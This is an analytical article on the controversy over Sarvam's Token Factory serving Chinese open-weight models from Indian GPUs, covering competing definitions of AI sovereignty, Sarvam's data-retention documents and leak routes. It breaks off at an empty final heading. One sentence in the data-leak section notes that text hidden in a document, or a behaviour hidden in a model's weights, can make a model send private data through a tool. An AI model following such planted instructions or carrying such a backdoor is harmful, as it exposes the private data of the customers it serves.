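# Does hosting foreign open-weight models count as AI sovereignty? The dispute over Sarvam's Token Factory

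## What Sarvam launched and what was said about it

Token Factory is a service from the Indian company Sarvam that sells access to AI models running on computers in India. Sarvam opened it to developers and businesses on 17 November 2026. One of the models is Sarvam's own, and most of the rest come from Chinese companies. Within days, critics called this a contradiction, because Sarvam had trained its own models with government help and one of its founders had spent the year warning against dependence on foreign AI. Sarvam and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) answered that the service keeps Indian data in India and brings in the revenue that an Indian AI company needs. The dispute is about whether running a foreign model in India counts as "AI sovereignty", a phrase that both sides use but seldom define.

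### The company

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam in 2023. Raghavan had worked for years on Aadhaar, India's digital identity programme, and the company has kept close ties to the state. Its software now powers Aadhaar's voice services in ten languages, according to Dhruvaraj's *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (2026). Sarvam makes language models, speech recognition, translation and document tools for 22 Indian languages. It calls itself a "full-stack sovereign AI platform", where "full-stack" means that it builds the models, the applications that use them and the infrastructure they run on. Most public information about its funding concerns private investors. The Indian IT company HCLTech invested $150 million in June, in a round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $75 million, according to CNA's *Indian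 AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026).

The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, subsidises the use of GPUs, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models. Sarvam used GPUs from the programme to train two models from scratch, starting from random values instead of adapting another developer's finished model. The models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, are named for their size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a keynote on 20 February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty* (2026), Raghavan said that Sarvam could not have trained such models without the mission's grant.

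### What a customer buys

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, or parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it, but usually doesn't publish the training data. The Chinese lab DeepSeek releases its models this way, as does Sarvam. According to Sarvam's post on its 30B and 105B models, their weights are available on AI Kosh, an Indian government repository, and on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI does not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, so customers must send text to servers that OpenAI or one of its partners runs.

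Open-weight models are easy to download, but the larger ones need clusters of GPUs that few startups can afford or would want to maintain. Token Factory runs the models for its customers. According to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026), a customer connects its software to Sarvam's API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), picks a model from the list and sends it some text. Sarvam's GPUs run the model on that text and return the answer. Running a trained model this way is called inference. If the customer picks a DeepSeek model, DeepSeek's servers are not involved, because Sarvam has copied the model's weights onto machines in India.

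Customers pay by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one, for both the text they send and the text the model returns. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam set the price of its 105B model in July at $0.80 per million tokens. This is a "blended" price, averaged over input and output. At that rate, a customer who sends a 9,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays about 0.8 cents.

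Sarvam also made its API compatible with OpenAI's, so a company with software written for OpenAI's models can move to Token Factory by changing little more than the API address and the model name. Switching between Sarvam 105B and a Chinese model in the catalogue requires changing only the name.

Sarvam's business is a common one. American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI also sell hosted inference, and *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) uses this comparison to defend Sarvam.

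### The catalogue

On 20 November Business Standard listed seven models:

| Model | Developer | Developer's home country |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam | India |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China |
| GLM 5.3 and Flash | Z.ai | China |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | United States |

It is unclear whether a fourth Chinese developer, Alibaba, belongs in the table. *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), a story from the news agency ANI carried by webindia123, names Alibaba among the companies whose models Token Factory offers. Bordoloi names Alibaba's Qwen and counts eight models, six of them Chinese. Adding one Qwen model to the seven above gives the same count, so the accounts probably differ only over Qwen. They may describe the catalogue on different days. On either count, more than two-thirds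 of the models are Chinese and one is Indian.

Google's Gemma has attracted almost no comment. If critics objected to all foreign models, they should object to an American one as much as a Chinese one, so the lack of comment on Gemma suggests that some of the anger is about China in particular. Objections to Chinese models and to foreign models in general need different answers. People who worry about Chinese models are concerned about what might be inside them, or what a rival state might do with its influence over their makers. The broader objection is that India learns less when it takes its models from somebody else, which would be equally true if the whole catalogue were American.

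### From "digital colony" to Token Factory

Raghavan was warning about dependence on foreign AI well before the autumn. In the February keynote he said that India had to understand AI "from the foundational level" or become "a digital colony", dependent on other countries for a core technology. He presented Sarvam's sovereign models as the way to prevent this: "Rule number one is they are built from scratch." He said they depended on no other model in the world and on nobody else's data. He also had an answer to the objection that foreign models were better. He said the largest model and the fastest chip were passing advantages that sovereignty would beat over a long enough period. In June, after the HCLTech investment, he again called for spending on domestic models, compute and talent to cut dependence on foreign platforms, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign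 AI is no longer optional* (2026).

At the end of July, at its first developer conference, Epoch, Sarvam announced that it was training a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. It also announced an inference service, hosted in India, on which developers could run what Kanchwala describes as "leading AI models". Raghavan linked the service to "token sovereignty", by which he meant serving a larger share of India's demand for AI computing from infrastructure inside the country. This second use of "sovereignty" emphasises where the computing happens and leaves out who trained the model, which was the subject of rule number one in February.

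Sarvam was already hosting open-weight models before November. By 24 August Dhruvaraj was describing a product named Sarvam Inference that served them from Indian infrastructure. It is less clear which foreign models Sarvam offered over the summer, but DeepSeek was evidently in use before most people had heard of Token Factory. In a blogpost that Bloomberg cited in the launch week, Sarvam put the load on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone at over 450 billion tokens a day, a volume that would have taken time to build up. An even earlier hint appeared in a February 2026 background paper from PIB, the government's press office, which described Sarvam's workplace product as one that "integrates seamlessly with any model". The November launch mostly added a new name, a single API for everything and a public list of Chinese models.

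The timing made it look worse, because Raghavan's warning was back in the news. Hindustan Times covered it on 31 October in *Sarvam AI co-founder warns India risks becoming a 'digital colony'* (2026). On 17 November he repeated it in a keynote at the Bengaluru Tech Summit, saying India would end up a digital colony if it kept renting the stack and did not build its own sovereign models. According to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he described a loop in which an Indian user asks an AI system a question, the data leaves the country, a foreign company trains its models on it, and the better models attract more Indian users. He took no pride in India being the largest user of ChatGPT. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, comparing this with the colonial economy, which had exported cotton and imported cloth.

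Sarvam published its blogpost opening Token Factory on the same day. (Bordoloi puts the launch on 16 November, but Business Standard's report from the day itself has the post on Tuesday the 17th.)

The cotton comparison combines a complaint about exporting data with one about importing intelligence. The first concerns where Indians' questions and documents end up, and running the service on Indian GPUs is at least a direct attempt to address it. The second concerns who makes the models, and most of the models in Token Factory's catalogue are foreign, although an Indian company hosts them.

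### The critics

Bloomberg's Saritha Rai reported the reaction on 19 November, in a story Business Standard ran as *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). She called Sarvam "the poster child" for India's push to create AI services suited to its own languages and cultures, and traced the anger to its being one of the first startups to receive government-subsidised compute. Her story mentions "a rash of comments online" questioning the company's mission but quotes none of them, and later reports quote few. The critics named in print are milder than the word "backlash" suggests.

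Bordoloi, a technology columnist, defends Sarvam, with concessions. "The naysayers have a point," he writes. "But only half of one." He grants that Sarvam has received a good deal of government money, so the public is in a way subsidising GPUs that mainly host Chinese models. (The founders flatly deny this.) He also mentions worries about data security in Chinese models. But he argues that Sarvam needs to survive, because it has investors who want returns and a startup whose founders chose "ideological purity over survival" would be of no use to anyone.

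On 24 November, Srinath Sridharan, a corporate adviser and independent director, and Anand Venkatanarayanan, a researcher on security and digital policy, published a sterner piece, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* They call the questions about Sarvam "legitimate" and hold that a company receiving public support "must remain accountable for the technological capabilities it was expected to develop". But they mostly criticise the government, which they say has given scarce computing to a few chosen model-builders and neglected everything else an AI industry needs. They see Sarvam's turn to hosting as a consequence of that.

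They raise a security concern unrelated to China. When a bank sends its documents to an inference provider, any weakness in the provider's security becomes a weakness in the bank's, and India has no mature standard for such providers and little market for products that check them. They do not accuse Sarvam of any lapse, but their argument implies that knowing a GPU is in India gives a customer little information about how well the operator guards it.

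Raghavan's own speeches support a stronger case against Sarvam than either article makes. In February he told Indians to discount the temporary lead of foreign models, because sovereignty would outlast it. Token Factory offers Sarvam 105B alongside the leading Chinese models, and a customer who picks DeepSeek because it works better is doing what he advised against. In November he warned against renting the stack, but that customer is still renting, though from an Indian company, a model that engineers in China designed and trained.

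One version of the complaint about public money applies even if every chip behind Token Factory is privately funded. Besides GPU hours, government support gave Sarvam a team that had trained a large model from scratch and a reputation as India's answer to the American and Chinese labs. A critic can say that Sarvam is now using that team and reputation to find customers for other countries' models. That argument is about what the public was entitled to expect in return for its support.

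### The founders

Kumar and Raghavan answered in a joint interview with Bloomberg, in the same 19 November story. "We haven't changed our motto," Kumar said, adding that Sarvam would keep building AI models for India and would be a full-stack company. He said Sarvam was offering Token Factory because building models takes a lot of capital, and selling tokens brings in revenue that makes the business sustainable.

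Asked about public money, Raghavan said the new service runs on separate infrastructure and "those chips are entirely funded by private money". By 23 November Kumar had made the same point on X. He wrote that Sarvam had used its subsidised GPUs to train the 105B model from scratch, and that it served open-weight models "on GPUs we have privately procured, without any government support". He added that some 20 startups had received subsidised GPUs under the mission, so Sarvam was hardly a special case. So far, only the founders' statements support the claim that the two sets of chips are separate.

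Raghavan repeated the argument about data from his speech. He told Bloomberg that any model on outside servers, open or proprietary, carries a risk that data will leak, while Token Factory keeps Indian users' data inside the country. Otherwise, he said, Indians would pay for their tokens and then "double-pay with their own data", which foreign companies would collect.

This defence is strongest when Token Factory is compared with what Indian companies would otherwise use. Kumar wrote on X that India imports most of the tokens it uses. ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India by May and Google's Gemini had 229 million, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Dhruvaraj. These are consumer apps, while Token Factory sells to businesses and developers, so the figures are a better measure of how much foreign AI India uses than of how much Sarvam could replace. Without Token Factory, some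 Indian companies would use Sarvam 105B, but many would presumably send their data to an American company whose model they can neither download nor inspect. Compared with that, an Indian operator running a model whose weights it holds looks like a gain in independence. It would look like a retreat if India had its own model of equal quality, but it does not have one yet.

The founders say they are building a trillion-parameter model. Kumar told the Epoch audience in July that it would arrive within six months, which means by the end of January 2027. If it comes out on time and customers choose it over the Chinese models offered alongside it, the charge that Sarvam has given up on Indian AI will be hard to sustain. Long delays would strengthen that charge.

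The founders could also point out that they hid nothing, since they had announced hosted inference at a conference in July, presenting it as token sovereignty, without provoking anything like the reaction of November. But Raghavan kept using the older language, which weakens this defence. A listener who heard him contrast renting with building in Bengaluru on 17 November would have had little reason to guess that the company's news that day was a rental service for foreign models. The company's website has the same problem. It presents Sarvam AI's platform as "sovereign by design", "developed and operated entirely in India", with models "trained on sovereign data". These claims are at least arguable for Sarvam 105B. DeepSeek and Kimi, when Sarvam hosts them, are operated in India but were developed elsewhere.

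### The ministry

S Krishnan, the Secretary of MeitY and its most senior civil servant, told reporters on 25 November that the government saw no misuse of the IndiaAI Mission's support, "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on "the experience that people have", according to an ANI story on webindia123. He did not mention an audit, so his remarks show only that the ministry had heard the company's account and did not dispute it. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) went further and used "clean chit", the Indian English term for a full exoneration, in its headline.

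Krishnan reasoned that the government's support for Sarvam is separate from the service. The mission backed Sarvam to build indigenous models, and the company has delivered a 105-billion-parameter model and several others. The government is still supporting its work on the trillion-parameter model. By this reasoning, if the public is getting the models it paid for, Sarvam can decide what to sell on its own hardware. Krishnan also thought the service was reasonable because "AI companies also require a revenue model", and he said that several other startups had come to the ministry with similar offerings.

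He then volunteered that the government does something similar, using what he called "harness-based services" internally. A harness is software that wraps around one or more models and manages their work. He said these services run on open-weight models so that "the data does not leak out of the country". This is a stronger endorsement than a finding of no misuse, because it means the ministry sees local hosting as a worthwhile protection and relies on it for its own work. He did not say which models the government runs, so the remark does not show that Indian officials are using Chinese ones.

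No further official statement appears to have followed by early December. Krishnan had responded clearly enough to a charge of misuse. Neither he nor the founders, in their interview, claimed that a Chinese model becomes Indian when it runs on a GPU in India.

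## What "AI sovereignty" means and how to test for it

The founders and the ministry defend Token Factory by pointing to where the computing happens and where the data stays. The critics are concerned with independence. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026), a version of the Bloomberg story, traces the anger to Sarvam's role as a leading advocate of India's "AI independence". A country that runs DeepSeek's models still depends on DeepSeek's engineers for the next one. The two sides define sovereignty differently, so they could agree on every fact about the service and still disagree about whether it is sovereign.

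Governments use the word just as loosely. *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?* (Huynh, 2026) compares the European Union, which wants to restrict foreign cloud providers from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba data centres so that it can stop using either. Both call their policy AI sovereignty. Speakers at India's AI summit in February offered two more versions. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* (consensusdrift), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told governments they could have sovereign AI now by adopting the American stack while their national champions developed their own. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said no country should "serve only as a market where foreign companies sell their models", The Innovator reports. Sarvam's business plan is close to Kratsios's advice, with Chinese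 technology in place of American, since it plans to sell the foreign model today and train the Indian one for later.

### Published definitions

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, develop, and regulate digital or AI systems", and so to keep control over them. It adds that scientific and technical capability may matter more here than formal legal authority. Token Factory has trouble meeting the "develop" part of this definition. Indian engineers can study a downloaded Kimi model and the Indian government can regulate its use, but no one in India helped make it.

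*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on the water and energy that sovereign computing consumes, gives a looser definition. Under it, a country must be able to govern important AI systems in line with its own law and public interest, while keeping "sufficient operational autonomy over data, compute, model adaptation, and safety controls". The country has to be able to adapt models but not create them, so an Indian operator that can fine-tune DeepSeek (train it further to change its behaviour) and add its own safeguards might meet this standard, even though the model was trained in China. That depends on how much autonomy is "sufficient", which the paper doesn't specify.

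*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology, treats sovereignty mainly as a state's ability to choose deliberately how it will adopt, govern and use AI. The institute's press release, *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), describes this as "strategic agency, not self-sufficiency". A country could be sovereign in this sense without any models of its own, as long as it had knowingly chosen to depend on others. This definition is awkward for Sarvam's defenders because it isn't clear that the Indian state chose anything. The company picked the catalogue, and a senior official said a week later that he saw no misuse.

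Under the strictest definition, a country's sovereignty depends on how much of the technology behind AI it makes and owns itself and could "reproduce" if it had to. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), who want an alternative, say in *Programmable Sovereignty* that most scholars and policymakers hold this view. Only the United States can meet that standard, and China to a lesser extent. García-Herrero and Dutta call this the "N-2 problem" because every other country ends up dependent on one or both of them.

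Sarvam's own standard, "token sovereignty", is useful in that it can be measured. Kumar says India uses a few trillion tokens a day, according to the ANI story on webindia123. Sarvam says it serves 450 billion a day with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If both figures are right and the customers are mostly Indian, one Chinese model on Sarvam's GPUs already meets roughly a tenth of the country's demand. A critic would take that as proof that the standard is inadequate, because it counts a Chinese model's output as sovereign.

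### The Indian government's wording

Two February 2026 background papers from the Indian government's press office (PIB) describe AI as a stack of five layers. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) lists them as applications, models, compute (chips), data centres and networks, and energy. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) lists much the same layers and calls them "interconnected national capabilities".

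The stack paper judges data centres by where they are and models by who made them. It counts investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google among India's achievements, and says that both foreign and Indian money help to keep models and data "hosted within the country". On models, it says that the IndiaAI Mission is developing 12 "indigenous" ones, that startups get subsidised computing "to support sovereign model development", and that the aim is to reduce dependence on "external model ecosystems". Token Factory fits the wording on data centres well and the wording on models poorly, which may be why both sides can believe that government policy supports them.

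Both papers also describe benefits of borrowing. The stack paper credits open-source models with lowering costs and making it easier to adapt AI to local languages, and describes India's own effort as "building on this shift". The other paper praises the AIKosh repository for sparing developers the work of "building from scratch", which Raghavan had made his rule number one. But it also says India is developing its own large models, trained on Indian data and languages, and that this strengthens "technological self-reliance".

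Neither paper defines "sovereign" or "indigenous". Both use the words almost interchangeably for models that Indian organisations develop with the mission's help, and neither specifies whether a fine-tuned foreign model would qualify. The papers are background notes for the press, so they aren't legally binding. A legally binding definition, if one exists, is more likely to be in the mission's calls for proposals or its agreements with the startups.

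### Four questions

Anyone assessing a hosted model can set aside the word "sovereignty" for now and ask four questions. Who can see the data? Who can cut off the supply? Who shapes the model's behaviour? Does the country become better able to build models itself?

The question about data is decisive for anyone concerned with data sovereignty. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, following Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, defines data sovereignty as legal jurisdiction over personal and government data, and distinguishes it from cloud sovereignty, which concerns where the servers are and who has access to them. Using a GPU in India therefore doesn't settle the question, because the operator's staff may be able to read what customers send, and a foreign government may have some legal power over the operator. Krishnan's case for open-weight models depends almost entirely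 on this question.

*Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (Srinivasan, 2026) argues that India needs to be a country that "cannot be switched off", but doesn't need to win the race to build the best model. By that standard, which is mainly about supply, a downloaded Chinese model might do as well as an Indian one. Kumar drew a sharper line in June when, commenting on a ban affecting Anthropic's Fable model, he warned Indians not to mistake access for ownership (Business Today, *Don't confuse access with ownership*, 2026). Open weights fall between access and ownership. Sarvam's copy of DeepSeek's model gives it more than access, but no say over whether DeepSeek publishes the next version.

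If sovereignty means governing AI according to national law and the public interest, the question about behaviour is the decisive one. A model's developer chooses the training data and fine-tuning, which affect the answers the model gives and the requests it refuses. An operator that holds the weights can change some of this behaviour. How much it can change, and whether it would notice everything that needed changing, are technical questions that don't depend on where the GPUs are.

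Carnegie's test ("develop") and the strict definition ("reproduce") both depend on whether India learns to build. Raghavan's "digital colony" speech in February focused on the same question. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan want to measure India's ambitions more broadly, by the depth of its whole AI industry, whose needs they say include inference infrastructure, applications, chips and security products as well as foundation models. By that measure, a company that learns to serve hundreds of billions of tokens a day has added to India's abilities, even if the model came from Hangzhou.

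The answers can conflict. Sarvam 105B running on an American company's servers in Virginia would be good evidence that India can build models, but it would leave Indian data exposed. Running DeepSeek on a GPU in Mumbai would leave the data better protected but wouldn't show that India can build models. The Atlantic Council, another American think tank, says the various goals of sovereign AI call for different levels of indigenous capability. For example, a hospital summarising patient records should care most about who can read them, and may reasonably not care who trained the model.

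### A matter of degree, or all or nothing?

The main disagreement about AI sovereignty is over whether good answers to some of these questions can make up for a bad answer to another.

Most of the recent policy work says that they can. In Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution, governments are to go through the stack layer by layer, weigh the strengths and dependencies at each, and aim for "managed interdependence". Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, a paper written with developing economies like India in mind, turn the same idea into arithmetic. They divide sovereignty into four pillars: data, compute, models and norms (a country's rules and safety standards). Their index is a weighted sum, which in simple notation is

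S = w₁ × data + w₂ × compute + w₃ × models + w₄ × norms

Suppose a Chinese model on Token Factory gets these invented marks, on a scale from 0 to 1: 0.9 for data, 0.6 for compute, 0.1 for models and 0.8 for norms. If each pillar carries a quarter of the weight, the total is 0.6. If models carry 0.7 of the weight and the other pillars 0.1 each, the total falls to 0.3, even though the service is the same. The disagreement is then about how much weight each pillar should carry, which evidence about GPUs can't settle.

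Another problem with a sum is that it sets no minimum. Any improvement raises the score, so almost any product can truthfully claim to increase sovereignty. Wright (2026), in *Sovereign AI*, reports a Stanford analysis of the sovereignty offers of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. It found that these can increase a country's control over infrastructure and data, but often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" its dependence on the companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) questions the stack itself. It argues that talk of a sovereign stack can turn a political value into a technical shopping list that expands the private sector's reach. The paper draws on company material, including Nvidia's blog posts on "sovereign" AI up to December 2025, and compares it with the way foreign oil companies once presented themselves in the Middle East. It also cites earlier work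 that identified Nvidia as one of the first and main promoters of the phrase "sovereign AI". Nvidia is also an investor in Sarvam, which markets itself in the same terms. This doesn't make the layered view wrong, but it's a reason to be careful when the company being scored has helped to set the criteria.

People on the other side reject adding up scores. They think a country without its own model lacks the essential part, and that good marks for data centres or anything else can't compensate. Raghavan was close to this position in February.

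A test that requires every layer of the stack to be domestic would rule out Sarvam 105B too, because India has chip projects under way but still imports the processors used to train its large models. Sarvam 105B was developed using the IndiaAI Mission's subsidised computing, and the stack paper describes a pool of 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs, which Google designs. The same test would rule out any model from a country that buys its chips abroad. It is no use for criticising Token Factory, because it doesn't distinguish the Indian model in the catalogue from the Chinese ones.

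Defenders of the strict view can reply that a model is essential in a way that a chip isn't. A model's developer decides much of what it says about Indian history, whereas a GPU does the same arithmetic for every model and has no effect on what it says. A team that has trained a large model also knows how to train the next one, which a team doesn't learn by only buying chips or downloading weights. Durability doesn't support the distinction, because downloaded weights, like purchased chips, keep working whatever the maker's government does, and weights never wear out. The strict view therefore has good reasons to treat the model as essential when the question is about behaviour or learning to build, but hardly any when the question is who can read a hospital's records.

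The ability to build models comes in degrees. A team learns something from fine-tuning a foreign model and much more from training a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. This ability also fades, so a country that trained one good model in 2026 and none afterwards would soon lose what it had gained. Singh and Sengupta say that sovereignty can't be a one-off achievement because it needs continuing technical capacity.

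The layered view also needs correcting, because a weakness in one layer can affect others. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) accepts that partial sovereignty is the realistic outcome for most projects, but holds that a weakness in one layer limits control over every layer above it, however sound those layers are. The paper also separates legal sovereignty, meaning formal control over ownership, jurisdiction and access, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to see what a system is doing and act on it. Its layers differ from the Indian government's, but the same reasoning applies. In the government's stack, models rest on chips and applications rest on models. A foreign chip would then limit India's control over an Indian model, while a foreign model would limit India's control over the applications Indians use, but not over the data centre underneath. By this reasoning,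 imported chips are the deeper problem, which is roughly the opposite of what the strict view implies. It also means that a judge shouldn't average the four answers, but should give more weight to a weakness that undermines the other answers.

Some of the dispute over Token Factory arises because people are judging different things. If the strict test is whether India has a model of its own, India passed it with Sarvam 105B, and still passes after Sarvam adds DeepSeek to its catalogue. But a company that picks Kimi from that catalogue fails a test of whether a particular customer is using an Indian model, even if Indian models are also available. Critics who say Sarvam has abandoned sovereignty are talking about the country's future, while the founders usually respond by talking about the service.

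The government may be moving towards both standards. On 9 November, just over a week before the launch, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) quoted unnamed officials who wanted more Indian AI in critical sectors such as defence and aerospace. One said that the government might ask critical departments to "completely avoid" frontier models from non-Indian companies. Read literally, that would exclude DeepSeek even if it ran on a GPU inside the ministry. Sixteen days later, Krishnan praised open-weight models because they keep data in the country. The two positions are compatible if the strict rule is for defence and the looser one for ordinary business, but no one in government has yet said which uses each rule would cover.

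## Does the data stay under Indian control?

Krishnan and Raghavan both defend hosting open-weight models by arguing that it keeps data in India. Of the four questions, the one about data probably suits Token Factory best. But Sarvam's own documents contradict each other on what data it keeps and where, and a customer's protection depends far more on its contract with Sarvam than on the openness of the weights.

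### One request, step by step

Suppose a lender in Pune uses software that sends an 80,000-token loan file to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Token Factory for a summary. According to Sarvam AI's *Chat Completion*, a reference page for developers, each request contains the model's name, some settings and the whole conversation so far. If the lender asks a follow-up question, its software therefore sends the loan file again.

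The request goes first to the control plane, which, according to Business Standard, manages and routes requests and adjusts capacity to demand. The control plane doesn't have to store the loan file, but Sarvam needs a record of who made the request and how many tokens to bill. Under Sarvam AI's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company keeps usage logs and technical data for at least a year, which it treats as a legal minimum. These include IP addresses and records of API calls. The policy does not specify whether those records ever contain any of the prompt.

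The request next reaches the engine, the software that runs the model on GPUs. During prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt and computes a set of numbers for each token. During decode, it uses those numbers to generate the answer one token at a time. In both stages the loan file is normally unencrypted in the machine's memory, where an administrator with enough access could in principle read it. Sarvam AI says in its *Sarvam Trust Center* that it gives staff only the access they need and reviews that access every quarter. It also says enterprise customers can hold their own encryption keys, so that "even we cannot see your data at rest". "At rest" means in storage, so the keys don't hide the file from a machine that is running a model on it.

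DeepSeek's model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, unless the customer turns this off. Sarvam AI's documentation page for the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017*, shows that the reasoning comes back in a separate field. The reasoning may well repeat the applicant's income and debts, so the lender has one more sensitive text to protect.

The cache stores the numbers from prefill so that the engine can reuse them when the next prompt begins the same way. Sarvam charges ₹14 per million fresh input tokens and ₹0.25 per million cached ones, an introductory price that runs to the end of 2026. Sending the loan file the first time costs about ₹1.12. Sending it again costs about two paise if the numbers are still in the cache, so both companies have a good reason to keep them there. Another host, DeepInfra, offers customers a fixed retention period of five minutes or an hour (*Prompt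 cache retention*). Sarvam's page for the DeepSeek model lists the discount but no time limit. A careful buyer would treat the cached numbers as a copy of the loan file, because the model can answer questions about the file from them even though they aren't readable text.

### What Sarvam keeps

Sarvam has published three different accounts of what happens to the prompt and the answer afterwards. One is *Every API you need*, an undated sales page.

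| | Sales page | Privacy policy, 29 July 2026 | Trust Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long Sarvam keeps prompts and answers | Deletes them after processing, unless the customer asks otherwise | 30 days after last access, unless the user changes the setting | The customer can set the period |
| Whether it trains on them | Never | Yes, unless the user opts out | Never "for other customers" |
| Whether data can go abroad | No | Yes, including to American cloud companies and some European model providers | Only if the customer asks |

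All three could be true of different customers. The privacy policy excludes content that Sarvam processes for business customers, such as those with enterprise accounts, which have their own agreements, so a bank that negotiates a contract may get everything the sales page promises. But the policy expressly covers text that users send to the chat API, and the sales page offers developers free credits to start on that API. A developer who signs up that way reads on one page that Sarvam never trains on API inputs and on another that it does by default.

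The contract supports the less generous version. Under Sarvam AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the company stores information in India but may transfer it to other countries where it or its suppliers operate. The terms took effect on the same day as the policy, incorporate it, and replace any earlier understanding between the parties, but a signed agreement takes precedence over everything else. The terms predate the November launch and don't name Token Factory, though they cover Sarvam's "developer platform, models and APIs". A customer could argue that the sales page counts as a notice about the product and is therefore part of the agreement, but having the promise in a signed contract would be much safer.

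The policy is also confusing. Sarvam calls its default for training "Opt-In" but describes an opt-out. It then gives a much narrower list of what it may use, such as usage statistics without identifiers and training data that users "choose to contribute". This looks more like careless drafting than a plan to harvest loan files, but a customer can't rely on that guess.

### How data could still leave

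The weights of a DeepSeek model can't by themselves send what the model reads back to China, although this is a common fear. They are numbers that the engine combines with the prompt to calculate the probability of each possible next token. That calculation doesn't open a network connection, so it gives DeepSeek, the company, no way of learning that the lender in Pune exists.

If the lender used DeepSeek's own app or API, it would send the loan file to DeepSeek. DeepSeek said in its 2025 privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. Chinese authorities can demand data stored there, and an Indian court would struggle to get it back. Hosting the model in India removes that problem, which is the clearest point in Sarvam's favour.

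The software around the weights can open outside connections. Developers sometimes publish program code along with a model, and files in some older formats can run code when an operator loads them. The engine may have bugs, or a reporting feature left on by mistake. An operator can deal with most of these risks by checking the code and blocking outgoing traffic from the machines that run the model.

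Tools are harder to control, because customers add them on purpose. A tool is a function, such as a web search, that other software can run when the model outputs a request. Sarvam's chat API supports only functions that the lender's own software runs, so that software determines whether to carry out each request. Sarvam also doesn't accept links to images on the web, so customers have to send the image itself. But if the lender connects a search engine, part of the loan file may end up in a search query. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google stores search queries derived from users' prompts for up to three days when a model uses its search, and customers can't disable this. Text hidden in a document can also cause a model to send private data through a tool, and so could a behaviour hidden in the model's weights.

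Data could also leave Indian control through Sarvam's suppliers. NVIDIA's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* lists NVIDIA Cloud Functions, a service for running AI workloads on GPUs, among the products Sarvam has used. The Trust Center lists a firewall and a monitoring service from Microsoft's Azure cloud, but it describes Sarvam's systems in general, so it doesn't show whether Token Factory's separate GPU clusters use them. Neither supplier necessarily sees any prompts, but a buyer would want to know whether they do, because monitoring systems often collect error messages, which can contain parts of the requests that caused them.

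### The market in stolen prompts

Someone could also steal the data and sell it. Companies that test banks' defences have long bought stolen passwords from underground marketplaces to see how far an attacker could get with them. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write that over the past two years these marketplaces have begun to offer prompts, reasoning traces and responses taken from inference providers, "reportedly at around $1,000 per terabyte". The material can include access tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub, browser cookies and the IP addresses of core banking systems.

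Sarvam says it serves 450 billion tokens each day on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.8 terabytes of data, which would sell for about $1,800 at $1 per gigabyte. A price this low suggests that sellers have a lot of this material and that buyers expect to search through most of it for a few useful secrets.

The two writers name neither the marketplaces nor the providers whose data turned up there, so their account supports a general worry about inference providers but isn't evidence about Indian ones in particular. They also cite "a recent Dragos report" for the claim that some providers have lost data and failed to honour settings meant to prevent retention. Dragos is an American company that specialises in the security of industrial systems. The article gives no title or date for the report, so readers can't check which providers it covers or how often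 this happened. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the claim until someone produces the report.

Their complaint that India lacks a mature security standard for inference providers does not depend on such a report. Sarvam holds two respected general certificates, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, which cover how a company manages security, including who has access and how it handles incidents. Neither was written for problems specific to inference, such as how long a cache lasts or whether one customer's cached prompt could affect another's request.

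### Do users of foreign models "double-pay"?

Raghavan complained in Business Standard that users of foreign AI give up their data as well as their money. That fairly describes many consumer apps, whose makers often train on conversations unless users object, but not the market in which Token Factory competes. OpenAI has told API customers since 2023 that it doesn't train on their data unless they agree, and other large providers make similar promises to businesses. A customer who distrusts those promises would be relying on the same kind of promise from Sarvam.

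Under its own July policy, Sarvam likewise charges some users for tokens and trains on what they write unless they opt out. Raghavan could reply that the data then improves an Indian model instead of an American one. That difference matters if the worry is the one behind his cotton comparison, but not to a borrower who didn't want anyone to train on the loan file.

As for his warning about leaks from outside servers, Sarvam's servers are outside servers too for the lender in Pune.

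### Location, law and security

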